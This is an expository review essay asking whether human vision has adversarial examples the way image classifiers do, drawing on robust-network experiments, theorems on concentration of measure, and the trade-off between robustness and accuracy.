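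Their answer is that only some of that sensitivity is useful. A network needs to respond to changes along the surface to distinguish cats from dogs, so training it to classify correctly counteracts the penalty in those directions but not in others. They measured this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks that they made robust in several ways, including adversarial training and smoothing. As they increased the robustness penalty, sensitivity off the surface fell first, while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. Under a still stronger penalty, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

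Alignment rose and then fell over the same range, peaking at intermediate robustness. Srinivas and colleagues measured it by comparing each network's gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image to make it more typical. The peak fits the results of Gaziv and colleagues, who influenced people most efficiently with the middle of their three robust networks. But Srinivas and colleagues used an automatic measure of visual similarity, not human judges, and they acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training must work this way.

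If the surface of real photographs is what matters, other training that teaches a network about that surface should also help. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) compares networks that share an architecture but are trained on different mixtures of two goals, classifying images and modelling what images look like. Networks trained on both goals matched human judgements of visual similarity better than networks trained on either alone. This measure differs from gradient alignment, and the mixed networks may also have been more robust, so the result does not rule out robustness as a cause.

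Training networks on human data can also make attacks on them look more meaningful to people. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, trained networks to base their decisions on the parts of objects that people had marked as useful for recognition. The smallest successful attacks on these networks then concentrated on those parts, such as a monkey's face. A ResNet-50 trained this way withstood changes about 60 per cent as large as an adversarially trained one did, although it had never trained on attacked images.

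The striking pictures of robust attacks may not be typical. In the same study, the smallest successful attacks on networks with ordinary adversarial training altered the background at least as much as the object. Salvatore and colleagues found another limit when they changed random noise until a network was more than 90 per cent confident of a category. For a network that classified 43 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, the results were unrecognisable in all ten categories. Even for one that reached 71 per cent, people could recognise only a few, including a horse, a dog and a deer. More robust networks generally have more recognisable gradients, as *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) also reports, but gradients that are a good guide near a photograph can be a poor one elsewhere.

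### Where robust networks and people part ways

Reznik and colleagues made 1,008 images to make pairs of robust networks disagree. One network might confidently choose lion and the other race car. These images test the networks where training gives them the least guidance. An image generator kept the pictures object-like, but they did not have to be close to any photograph.

Each of the four networks predicted people's choices at chance (48.6 to 51.3 per cent) on images aimed at it. The majority answer of the nine other people who saw the same image predicted those choices 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. When people said they were certain, the other viewers' majority predicted about 93 per cent of their answers, while the networks still predicted about half.

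No network stood out. In the most lopsided of the six pairings, people sided with one network only 58 per cent of the time. The four scores averaged about half only because the design forced them to.

Seventeen other robust networks agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. These milder figures are easier to interpret because Reznik and colleagues didn't use these networks to make the images. The best network reached 73.2 per cent, and all did better than chance. But the images were chosen to make robust networks disagree, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary photographs.

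Recordings from monkeys suggest that robust networks also differ from brains on unattacked images. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026) compared the two in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, using 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories. For each pair of categories, they found the direction of neural activity that best separated the two and scored every picture along it. They did the same for each network and correlated the scores. Two monkeys' scores correlated at 0.57. Standard networks correlated with the monkeys at 0.29 and robust networks at 0.27, so adversarial training had not made the networks more like the monkeys. It had made them more like one another, with robust networks correlating among themselves at 0.69.

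These findings are compatible with aligned gradients. A network's gradients can correctly show which changes make a cat more dog-like even if the network puts the boundary between cat and dog in a different place than people do. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of the training photographs, as Reznik and colleagues point out, so it does not determine where boundaries lie farther away. An attacker can influence people with a roughly correct direction, particularly when large changes are allowed. For very small changes, both the direction and the position of the boundary have to be right, which is a reason to expect today's robust networks to be weak tools for testing the crocodile conjecture.

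### Fooled observers or changed pictures?

Suppose an attack on a robust network changes a photograph of a cat by an L2 norm of 30, and everyone who looks at it reports a dog. Gaziv and colleagues count those reports as errors because they don't match the original label. On this reading, the attack fooled the observers, and people have adversarial examples at a perturbation size where researchers had thought human perception was stable.

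The other reading is that the attack turned the photograph into a picture of a dog, and the observers described it correctly. Tsipras and colleagues took this view of their own large changes, writing that changes of that size could alter an image's true class, which would make it impossible to train a network to resist them.

Other research counts the same human behaviour as correct and the network's as the error. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), researchers altered handwritten digits to change what people saw while a network's answer stayed the same. People gave a new label to 21 per cent of the digits after L-infinity changes of 0.3, and to 37 per cent after changes of 0.4. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that a robust network had learned to ignore changes that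 mattered, and agreed with people on only 38 per cent of such images, compared with 54 per cent for an ordinary network.

| Response to the altered cat photograph | If it still shows a cat | If it now shows a dog |
|---|---|---|
| A person reports a dog | Wrong, and a human adversarial example | Right |
| A robust network reports a dog | Wrong | Right |
| A network still reports a cat | Right | Wrong, because it ignored a real change |

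The experiments' implications for people depend on whether the observers' responses count as errors. If they do, the results support a version of the access view, because the weakness went unnoticed until researchers had better surrogates. If the responses were correct, the experiments have located a boundary between human categories, which is consistent with the absence view.

A small L2 change can add real content to a picture, so the size of a change cannot settle whether a viewer has been fooled. Two photographs typically differ by an L2 distance of 130, so a budget of 30 is enough to replace about (30/130)², or 5 per cent, of one photograph with a piece of another. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that is a patch 52 pixels square. Someone could paste a small, clear photograph of a dog into it, and nobody would say that a viewer who reported the dog had been fooled. Gaziv and colleagues'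 attacks differ from this example in that they spread their changes across the picture.

A better test is to compare the answer with that of an ideal observer who knows exactly how often photographs of cats and of dogs look like the altered picture. A person who mistakes a wax apple for a real one is wrong about the apple, but their eyesight is fine, because things that look like that are nearly always real apples. If the altered photograph resembles real photographs of dogs more than real photographs of cats, then answering "dog" is the same kind of mistake. ResNet-50's mistake about the bananas is different, because an ideal observer would still answer "bananas", since the altered picture is far more typical of photographs of bananas than of crocodiles.

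Given what researchers know about robust networks, most of Gaziv and colleagues' results are better compared to a wax apple, which people mistake for fruit because it looks like fruit. Their attacks added structure that people associate with the target animal, and people responded to that structure. The results show that human category boundaries lie closer to ordinary photographs than tests with random noise had suggested, but they are not good evidence that human vision has flaws like those of standard networks. Experimenters could check this for each image by using a diffusion model as a rough substitute for the ideal observer. If the model gave "cat" a much higher probability than "dog" for a picture that people confidently called a dog, those people would have made the kind of mistake that networks make.

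The dispute matters less as the allowed change gets smaller. At an L2 size of 3.9, the limit in the crocodile conjecture, the pasted patch would be about 7 pixels square, too small to show a recognisable dog. An optimised change can do more than a patch within the same limit, but if people reported a dog after a change that small, it would be hard to argue that the photograph had become a picture of a dog.

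## Do proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable apply to brains?

Kriegeskorte thought weak points seemed inevitable in any system that learns from limited examples. Since 2018, researchers have proved theorems with a similar conclusion, some of which cover every possible way of sorting images into categories. These proofs don't involve weights, gradients or neurons, so they apply to a brain as much as to a network. They would strongly support the access view if the images people look at met their assumptions.

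### Almost everything lies near the equator

On a globe, half the surface lies within 30 degrees of the equator. On a sphere of radius 1 in a space with 150,528 coordinates, one for each pixel value, half the surface lies within 0.1 degrees of the equator and 99 per cent within 0.4 degrees. The squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1, so with this many coordinates a typical one is only about 0.0026. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so it is usually small too. The same is true of any equator we choose, because no direction is special.

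If one hemisphere of a high-dimensional sphere is red and the other blue, nearly every red point is a tiny step away from a blue one. The same is true for a blue region of any other shape that covers half the sphere. Paul Lévy's isoperimetric inequality shows that, of all such regions, a hemisphere has the least area within a fixed distance of it, so a ragged or scattered blue region would be close to even more red points. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

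Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, turned it into a theorem about classifiers. Suppose every image is a point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and a classifier gives each point a label. Choose a label c that covers at most half the sphere. Everything with a different label then covers at least half, so the points within a distance ε of a different label cover at least as much as an enlarged hemisphere, which is a share of

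$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}$$

The remaining points lie deep inside the region labelled c. They are the only images of class c that the classifier gets right and that no change of size ε can push into another label. They cover very little of the sphere, but the images of class c might happen to cluster there. Let V be the peak density of the class, as a multiple of the density it would have if it covered the whole sphere evenly. The chance that a random image of the class lands among the safe points is at most V times their share of the sphere, so

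$$P(\text{wrong already, or within } \epsilon \text{ of a wrong label}) \;\ge\; 1 - V\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}$$

If two classes each fill one hemisphere evenly, V is 2. In 150,528 dimensions, a step of 0.01 can then change the label of at least 99.9 per cent of one class, apart from any images the classifier already gets wrong. This holds however the classifier works, and a person would count as one if we took her label for an image to be the answer she gives most often under fixed viewing conditions.

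The theorem shows that answers must be easy to change, but not that they must be wrong. A perfect classifier for the two hemispheres puts its border exactly where the classes meet, and nearly every image still lies close to that border. An image that crosses the border then belongs to the other class, so the new answer is correct. The image counts as adversarial only because the definition compares the classifier's answer with the image's original class. The same ambiguity arose with the photographs that Gaziv and colleagues turned into other animals.

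### From spheres to pictures

Photographs don't lie on a sphere. Their pixel values run from 0 to 1, which places them in a cube with 150,528 dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues reach the cube through the many-dimensional bell curve, for which an isoperimetric inequality also holds. A simple formula maps the bell curve onto the cube and shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π). For an L2 budget ε, and a class whose peak density is U times that of an even spread over the cube, the result is

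$$P(\text{wrong already, or within } \epsilon \text{ of a wrong label}) \;\ge\; 1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

The original paper prints the exponent as −2πε², but Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that the original paper's proof gives −πε². With either exponent, the bound would be alarming if classes were spread out. If U is 2 and the budget is a barely noticeable 1, the bound covers at least 98.6 per cent of the class.

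The crocodile conjecture is about a target chosen in advance, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove a version for targeted attacks. If the target label covers a share v of the cube, the attacker needs an extra budget of about √(ln(1/v)/π). For a label that covers a thousandth of the cube, the extra budget is only about 1.5.

The guarantee is far weaker for the L-infinity norm, in which Wichmann and Geirhos state their conjecture. Suppose a classifier only checks whether one pixel value is above 0.5. An L2 change of 0.5 is always enough to flip its answer. But if an attacker can change each pixel value by at most 0.01, the answer flips only when that value is already between 0.49 and 0.51, as it is in 2 per cent of evenly spread images. If 1,000 classes divided the cube equally and a classifier made no mistakes, a tighter form of the theorem would guarantee that about 8 per cent of a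 class is vulnerable to changes this small. So even under ideal assumptions, the theorem could not refute the crocodile conjecture for most photographs.

### Photographs fill almost none of the cube

Real classes are far from evenly spread. Suppose each of the 150,528 values in photographs of bananas stayed within half of its range. The photographs would fit into 1/2^150,528 of the cube, so U would be at least 2^150,528, a number with more than 45,000 digits. With a budget of 10, the exponential in the bound is about 10^−136, or 10^−273 with the misprinted exponent. Multiplying it by U still gives a number with more than 45,000 digits. The lower bound on the probability is 1 minus that number, which is negative, so any probability satisfies it.

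The table shows how large a change has to be before the cube theorem guarantees anything, for a class that evenly fills a box of the given size.

| Share of its range open to each value | Smallest L2 change with any guarantee |
|---|---|
| 99.8 per cent | 9.7 |
| 99 per cent | 22 |
| 90 per cent | 71 |
| 50 per cent | 182 |
| 10 per cent | 332 |

At half range, the guarantee covers only changes much larger than 130, the typical distance between two photographs. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could replace the bananas with a photograph of a crocodile. Photographs also have much less freedom to vary than the first rows of the table require, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

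Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how little space real classes take up, using pictures of vegetable seeds, prepared dishes and AI-generated scenes. They fitted the smallest box they could around each class, aligned with its main directions of variation. At 96 by 96 pixels, the average box had the volume it would have if each value were limited to between 5 and 10 per cent of its range. The boxes are probably too small, because the researchers had only a few hundred to a few thousand original pictures per class, to which they added 36 to 100 altered copies of each. But for the theorem to matter at a budget of 10, each value would need about 99 per cent of its range, so the theorem would not matter at that budget even if the boxes were far too small.

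Some classes may have no volume, because their images lie on a thin surface. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening such a class with a little random noise before applying the theorem. This doesn't help much in practice. If a class varies in only a few dozen ways and the noise changes each value by up to 0.01, the theorem guarantees adversarial examples only for L2 changes of about 430 or more, which is more than the distance from all black to all white.

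Similar assumptions appear in other theorems about robustness. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) identifies isoperimetry as a key assumption of Bubeck and Sellke's "law of robustness", which relates how smoothly a model can fit its data to how many parameters it has. Applying that law to brains would also require checking whether natural images satisfy this assumption.

### What a robust observer needs from the world

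Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, start from the other end. They take it that people are quite robust and ask what images must be like for this to be possible. They scale all images to fit in a ball of radius 1. If a classifier withstands every L2 change of size ε on all but a share δ of images, then at least one class must have a set S that contains at least 1 − δ of its images and whose volume satisfies

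$$\mathrm{Vol}(S) \;\le\; C\,e^{-n\epsilon}$$

where C is the volume of the whole region to which the classifier gives that label.

The proof removes a layer of thickness ε from a class's region, and the safe images of the class are those in the core that remains. A three-dimensional ball that loses the outer 1 per cent of its radius keeps 97 per cent of its volume, but a ball in 150,528 dimensions keeps only 10^−657 of it. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality for volumes shows that a region of any other shape inside the unit ball loses at least as large a share. So if nearly all of a class's images are safe, nearly all of them must lie in this tiny core.

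Pal and colleagues call such a class concentrated, which is confusing because concentration of measure occurs when points are spread out. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it localised instead.

Localised classes can still be impossible to classify robustly. Suppose photographs of bananas and crocodiles each fill half of the box where every pixel value is between 0.25 and 0.75. The theorem for the whole cube guarantees nothing about these classes, but the same proof works inside the box. Distances there are half as large, so an L2 change of 0.5 is enough to make any classifier mislabel at least 98.6 per cent of one class.

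Pal and colleagues' second theorem therefore adds a separation condition. Suppose each class has a set that contains at least 1 − δ of its images, and at most γ of its images lie within 2ε of another class's set. Then there is a classifier that an attacker with budget ε can defeat on at most δ + γ of images. This classifier gives an image a class's label if the image is within ε of that class's set and no other class's set. An image that starts in its own class's set and more than 2ε from the others keeps its label, because a change of at most ε leaves it within ε of its own set and more than ε from the rest.

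In their example on the sphere, one class lies within 0.1 of a pole, with a density that rises so steeply toward the pole that every distance from 0 to 0.1 is equally likely. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The first class has infinite peak density, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing. A classifier can put its border at 0.1. A step of 0.01 can then carry only the outermost tenth of the first class across it, and almost none of the second, nearly all of which lies around the distant equator. If the classes are equally common, about 95 per cent of all images are safe.

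The same may be true of photographs. Withstanding an L2 change of 3.9, the most that the crocodile conjecture allows, would require nearly every image to be 7.8 away from every other class's set. The typical gap between two photographs is far larger, but that doesn't show that nearly every image meets the requirement, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable to check for real images.

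The theorems also can't support Pal and colleagues' starting premise that people are robust. If people are robust, photographs must be localised. But the boxes show, without relying on any human observer, that photographs are localised anyway, so their localisation is no evidence that people are robust.

### How much do the images explain?

Another kind of theorem starts from the mistakes a classifier already makes on unaltered images. An attack succeeds on every image it can change into a misclassified one within its budget. If every small set of mistakes had to be close to almost all images, even a very accurate observer would be vulnerable. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested whether real image collections have this property. They looked for sets of mistakes with as few images nearby as possible, by drawing boxes around dense clusters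 of images and treating everything outside the boxes as a mistake.

On the small CIFAR-10 photographs, they found a set that contained 5.7 per cent of the test images, and only 8.1 per cent lay within an L-infinity distance of 2/255 of it, just under the conjecture's limit. For a distance of 8/255, their best set contained 5.9 per cent of the images, and 18.1 per cent lay within that distance. An observer could therefore misread 6 per cent of these photographs without being vulnerable on many more.

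Mahloujifar and colleagues also compared their results with a network protected by adversarial training, which got 12.7 per cent of the photographs wrong normally and 53 per cent wrong under attack at 8/255. They found a set of mistakes of similar size that grew to only 29 per cent under the same attack. The distribution of the images could account for at most a little over half of that network's failures. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the gap was much smaller, with 10.7 per cent for the network and 8.3 per cent for the best set. These figures are estimates from limited samples of tiny pictures. The researchers also warn that training a classifier whose mistakes fall only in such a set may be very difficult, or even infeasible.

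The number of dimensions can't fully explain adversarial examples, though people often blame it. Shafahi and colleagues enlarge an image of a digit by replacing each pixel with a b-by-b block of identical pixels. They prove that the L2 change needed to defeat the best possible classifier grows by exactly a factor of b, because a classifier can average each block back into one pixel. A visual system could likewise average away detail it doesn't need.

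Shafahi and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values each, with images of digits enlarged to a similar size (3,136 values). Networks were far easier to fool on the photographs, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this partly to the greater variety within each class of photographs. Human categories are at least as varied, which is a modest reason to doubt that people can resist large perturbations.

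Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the same pictures at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400. For the most robust network at each resolution, they measured the average squared change per value needed to fool it on 90 per cent of the images it had got right. As resolution increased, this fell by a factor of about 6 for the dishes and more than 20 for the AI-generated scenes, and they conclude that attacks get easier in higher dimensions. However, the total L2 size of the change grew from about 2.0 to 5.2 for the dishes and from 0.9 to 1.2 for the scenes. It would have grown 6.25-fold if the networks had averaged away the extra detail perfectly, so the networks seem to pick up new weaknesses from fine detail. The researchers do not settle whether geometry or network design is responsible.

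### Theorems about the observer

A proof can also make assumptions about the classifier instead of the images. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) studies networks with random weights, before any training. If every unit in the first layer receives all 150,528 values of an image, and the network's units treat positive and negative inputs symmetrically, then for any given image, a random draw of the weights has at least a 91 per cent chance of producing a network whose two-way answer can be flipped by some change of 2.6 per cent of the image's L2 norm. For an ordinary photograph, this is an L2 change of about 5. The result holds for every image, so it does not depend on how localised photographs are.

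The proof relies on the symmetry of random weights, which have no preferred direction. Rotating the image has the same effect as rotating the weights, so concentration of measure can be applied to the rotations instead of the photographs. For convolutional networks, whose first layer processes small patches, the guarantee depends on the number of channels at each location. A colour photograph has only three, so the theorem is of little use for these networks.

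Brains lack the symmetry that the proof needs. Cells in the eye and in early visual areas respond to small patches of the picture, not to random mixtures of the whole, and evolution and experience have shaped their connections. Daniely also cites other researchers' proofs that adversarial examples exist in some trained two-layer networks, but these networks are much simpler than brains.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a classifier's vulnerability to adversarial examples depends on how much of image space it assigns to a label. They made images from random noise and, for one category at a time, counted the dimensions in which those images varied substantially. For a standard ResNet-50, the count was more than 130,000 out of 150,528 dimensions. Natural photographs of a single category vary substantially in only about 20.

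A simple model shows why this might matter. If the images with a given label fill an ellipsoid, each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds about 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the squared distance is about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions and about 50 when it has all 3,072. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones gave each label to a lower-dimensional set of images, but even the best network's sets had about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for CIFAR-10 photographs.

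If the set of images that people would confidently call a crocodile were similarly small, most other pictures would be far from it, as the absence view requires. But Salvatore and colleagues did not test people; they used photographs as a stand-in for human perception. People also recognise crocodiles in cartoons, line drawings and noisy photographs, so the human set is larger than the set of photographs, and nobody knows by how much.

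### Refusing to answer and measuring differently

The theorems require a classifier to give every point in the cube one of its labels. Nearly all of those points look like static, and a person would normally say that static shows nothing. Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier with an "I don't know" option may escape the theorems, because its ordinary labels can cover very little of the cube. If "crocodile" covered only 1/2^150,528 of the cube, a targeted attack would need an extra L2 budget of 182. An attacker might still turn the bananas into something the observer couldn't identify, which would count as a successful untargeted attack.

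The test that Wichmann and Geirhos propose rules out this way around the theorem, because an observer must choose either banana or crocodile even for static. At least one of the two answers therefore covers half the cube or more. The theorem still guarantees nothing about real photographs of bananas, because they remain localised.

Another difficulty is that the L2 norm doesn't measure how different two images look to people. Dimming a whole photograph can produce a large L2 change without misleading anybody, while a much smaller change is obvious if it is confined to a few pixels. Even if the theorem applied to brains, the altered image it guarantees might look obviously different from the original. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of inevitability ill-posed, partly because the answer depends on the metric and the attacker's strength.

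Pal and colleagues built a classifier that takes advantage of this. They assume each class lies close to a flat, low-dimensional surface, and their classifier tolerates large changes in some directions and only small ones in others. On handwritten digits, it withstood some changes too large for randomized smoothing's guarantee to cover.

### Examples nobody can find and classifiers nobody can learn

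Even a proof that adversarial examples exist would not show that anyone could find them. In *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, Huang (2026) separates the question of how many images lie within a given distance of one that gets a different answer from the question of whether a particular attack can reach that answer. Huang compares this to the difference in computer science between a problem having a solution and a procedure being able to find it.

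Adversarial examples can exist without being feasible to find. Consider a hypothetical classifier that recognises objects perfectly, with one exception. It divides each of 100 particular pixel values by 5 and reports a crocodile if the remainders match a secret code. Within the budget of the crocodile conjecture, an attacker can move each value up or down by as much as two, which is enough to produce any remainder. Almost every photograph of bananas therefore has an adversarial example, but there are about 10^70 codes to try, and gradients don't help find the right one. If the classifier stored the code only in scrambled form, as websites store passwords, even an attacker who knew all its parameters could not feasibly recover the code.

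Nothing suggests that brains contain anything like this. But the example shows that the access view could be true even if white-box attacks on a brain failed.

A robust classifier may exist but be so hard to find that evolution and learning have failed to produce one, in which case brains would still have adversarial examples. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists under certain conditions but give no general way to construct it. They note that this is compatible with other researchers' proofs that robust classifiers can be computationally hard to find. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that learning to classify robustly can require many more examples than learning to classify accurately. These proofs of difficulty concern specially constructed problems, so they don't show that natural images are hard in the same way.

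### The same photographs, two observers

Tiny changes can fool a classifier even when the inevitability theorems don't apply to it, as ResNet-50 shows. ResNet-50 classifies the same kinds of photographs that people do. These photographs fill the same minute part of the cube of possible images and have the same gaps between classes, so the theorems don't guarantee that either ResNet-50 or a human brain has adversarial examples. Yet tiny changes fool ResNet-50, so the lack of a guarantee isn't evidence that brains are robust. A robust classifier of photographs may well exist, but facts about the photographs alone can't show whether a human brain is one.

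To learn more, researchers would need data on people, such as estimates of how much of image space a person would call a crocodile and how close that region comes to ordinary photographs of bananas. Random sampling won't find the closest points, so estimating that distance again depends on how well an attacker can search.

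## Does human vision show that robustness need not cost accuracy?

People recognise ordinary photographs well, and the tiny changes that defeat standard networks rarely mislead them. Adversarial training makes networks harder to fool, but it usually makes them less accurate on unaltered photographs. If human vision is both accurate and robust, this loss of accuracy must come from current methods, not from the task itself. But people would have to be both accurate and robust on the same task to show this, and no experiment appears to have tested whether they are.

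### What robustness costs

Swin-L, the best of the four robust networks that Reznik and colleagues studied, correctly classifies 79.7 per cent of unaltered ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy falls to 62.3 per cent under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. A much larger vision transformer, ViT-g/14, reaches 83.9 per cent on unaltered photographs and 71.0 per cent under attack, according to the survey *Adversarial Training* (2024).

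*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks from the public leaderboard RobustBench with standard networks. The best standard network classified 91.0 per cent of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, and the 30 robust ImageNet networks scored 17.9 percentage points lower on average. Much of this gap reflects differences in size, design and training data. Against standard networks of the same or a closely related design, the average gap was 8.5 points. Bunzel took some of the standard scores from networks trained with older recipes, so the real loss of accuracy may be larger.

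| Images and L-infinity budget | Network | Unaltered images (% correct) | Under attack (% correct) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, robust | 79.7 | 62.3 | Reznik and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14, robust | 83.9 | 71.0 | *Adversarial Training* |
| ImageNet | Best standard network | 91.0 | not given | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Top-ranked robust network | 93.7 | 73.7 | RobustBench |
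| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | A standard and a robust network combined | 95.2 | 69.7 | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard network listed for reference | 94.8 | 0.0 | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10 | Best standard network | 99.5 | not given | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Top-ranked robust network | 75.2 | 42.7 | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-100 | Best standard network | 96.1 | not given | Bunzel |

How much accuracy robust networks lose depends heavily on the task. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both consist of tiny photographs, but CIFAR-10 has 10 categories and CIFAR-100 has 100. Compared with standard networks of similar design, robust networks lost an average of 7.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Finer categories may not be the only reason for the larger loss, since CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training pictures per category.

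### One reliable feature and 10,000 faint ones

Tsipras and colleagues built a simple task in which a classifier cannot become robust without losing accuracy. Every item belongs to one of two classes, say cats and dogs. One feature is either +1 or −1 and indicates the right class 95 per cent of the time. Each of the other features varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 around a mean of +η for cats and −η for dogs.

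Suppose there are 10,000 of these faint features and η is 0.03. Each one indicates the right class 51.2 per cent of the time, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is right 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every faint feature to where it would be for the other class, which makes the average wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. The same budget is far too small to flip the reliable feature from +1 to −1.

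The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. If the reliable feature is right with probability p, and a classifier makes mistakes on at most a share δ of unaltered items, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 19 per cent.

On 5 per cent of unaltered items, the reliable feature is wrong and the faint features are right. A classifier that is 99 per cent accurate can misclassify at most a fifth of these items, so it must follow the faint features on at least four fifths of them. Now the attacker reverses the faint features of the other 95 per cent of items. The altered items look exactly like the original 5 per cent, but now the faint features are wrong. The classifier still follows them at least four fifths of the time, so it classifies at most a fifth of the altered items correctly, or 19 per cent of all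 items. It could do better on the remaining 5 per cent only by making more mistakes on ordinary items.

A classifier that uses only the reliable feature scores 95 per cent with or without the attack, so in this task giving up about five points of accuracy is enough to become robust. More training data would not remove this trade-off, because the theorem applies even to a classifier built using the exact distribution of the features.

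### Which assumption creates the conflict?

The conflict arises because the attacker can completely reverse the features needed for the last few points of accuracy. If the attacker could change each feature by only 0.01, the average of the faint features would still be right 97.7 per cent of the time. A classifier could then rely on them and be more accurate and more robust than one that used only the reliable feature.

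The theorem also counts the original class as the right answer after the attack. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that, in a version with one faint feature, the altered items are not proper adversarial examples. This objection is stronger with 10,000 faint features. After a typical attack, the reliable feature favours the original class by 19 to 1, but the faint ones favour the other class by tens of millions to 1. An ideal observer who did not know about the attack would therefore choose the other class too, so by that standard the classifier was misled by the evidence, like a person who takes a wax apple for a real one.

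The same conflict could arise with photographs if they contain faint patterns that are useful but easy to reverse, and if no other features could replace those patterns.

### Are real categories far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image collections do not force a choice between the two. For each CIFAR-10 test photograph, they found the nearest training photograph from a different category. The smallest of these L-infinity distances was 0.22, about seven times the usual limit on perturbation size, 0.031. For ImageNet photographs sorted into broad animal groups, the smallest distance was also 0.22, compared with a limit of 0.005. A few duplicated or very noisy training pictures were exceptions.

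Like Pal and colleagues, they prove that well-separated classes allow a robust classifier. If every two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each picture to the class with the closest member is perfectly accurate and withstands changes of up to r. The example by Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet this condition, because its two classes overlap.

This shows that a suitable classifier exists but not how to learn it. The classifier in the proof requires every picture that could belong to each class. With only a training set, it would give each new picture the label of the nearest training photograph, which is a poor way to recognise new pictures. The measured distances also don't show that the photographs differ much overall. An L-infinity distance of 0.22 between two CIFAR-10 photographs means only that at least one of their 3,072 values differs by that much.

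Yang and colleagues blame the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on how researchers train networks. Their adversarially trained network classified 93 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 44 per cent of attacked test images, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, improved the results. On photographs of house numbers, it raised one robust network's accuracy from 91.9 to 94.1 per cent on unaltered images and from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent under attack. A standard network still did better on unaltered images, with 96.7 per cent, but almost always failed under attack.

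More data and larger networks have also helped. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained ViT-g/14 on a web-scale image collection and raised the record for ImageNet accuracy under L-infinity attack by 11.4 points. Their paper lists Swin-L at 78.9 per cent on unaltered photographs and 59.6 per cent under attack, slightly lower than in the 1,000-photograph test by Reznik's team. ViT-g/14 scores 5 points higher than Swin-L on unaltered photographs and 11 points higher under attack.

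Accuracy and robustness can therefore improve together, so the loss of accuracy measured in any one year is not fixed. But ViT-g/14 is still about seven percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs than the best standard network. Better methods may close the gap, or some of it may come from predictive patterns that no robust classifier can use.

### Patterns that people may ignore

Some of the patterns that attacks exploit seem to be useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) cites a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and co-workers, who altered pictures until a network mislabelled them, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. A person looking at the training set would see, for example, dogs labelled as cats. Yet the new network learned to classify unaltered pictures correctly, so the attacks must have added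 patterns that really occur in the category named by the wrong label.

These patterns resemble the faint features in the example by Tsipras and colleagues. If people don't use such patterns, attacks that change them would be unlikely to fool people, but people would also miss some of the information available to a network. Human vision would then have gained robustness by giving up some accuracy.

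Gorton and Lewis offer another explanation, superposition. Suppose a network represents 100 features using only 20 units. It can't give every feature its own unit, so it represents each one as a pattern across several units, and the patterns overlap. This works well if few features are present at once, but an attacker can use the overlaps to imitate a feature that isn't there. If one feature's pattern overlaps with each of the other 99 by 0.2, changing each of those by 0.05 in the right direction shifts the first by 99 × 0.2 × 0.05, or about 1, which is as much as if the missing feature were fully present.

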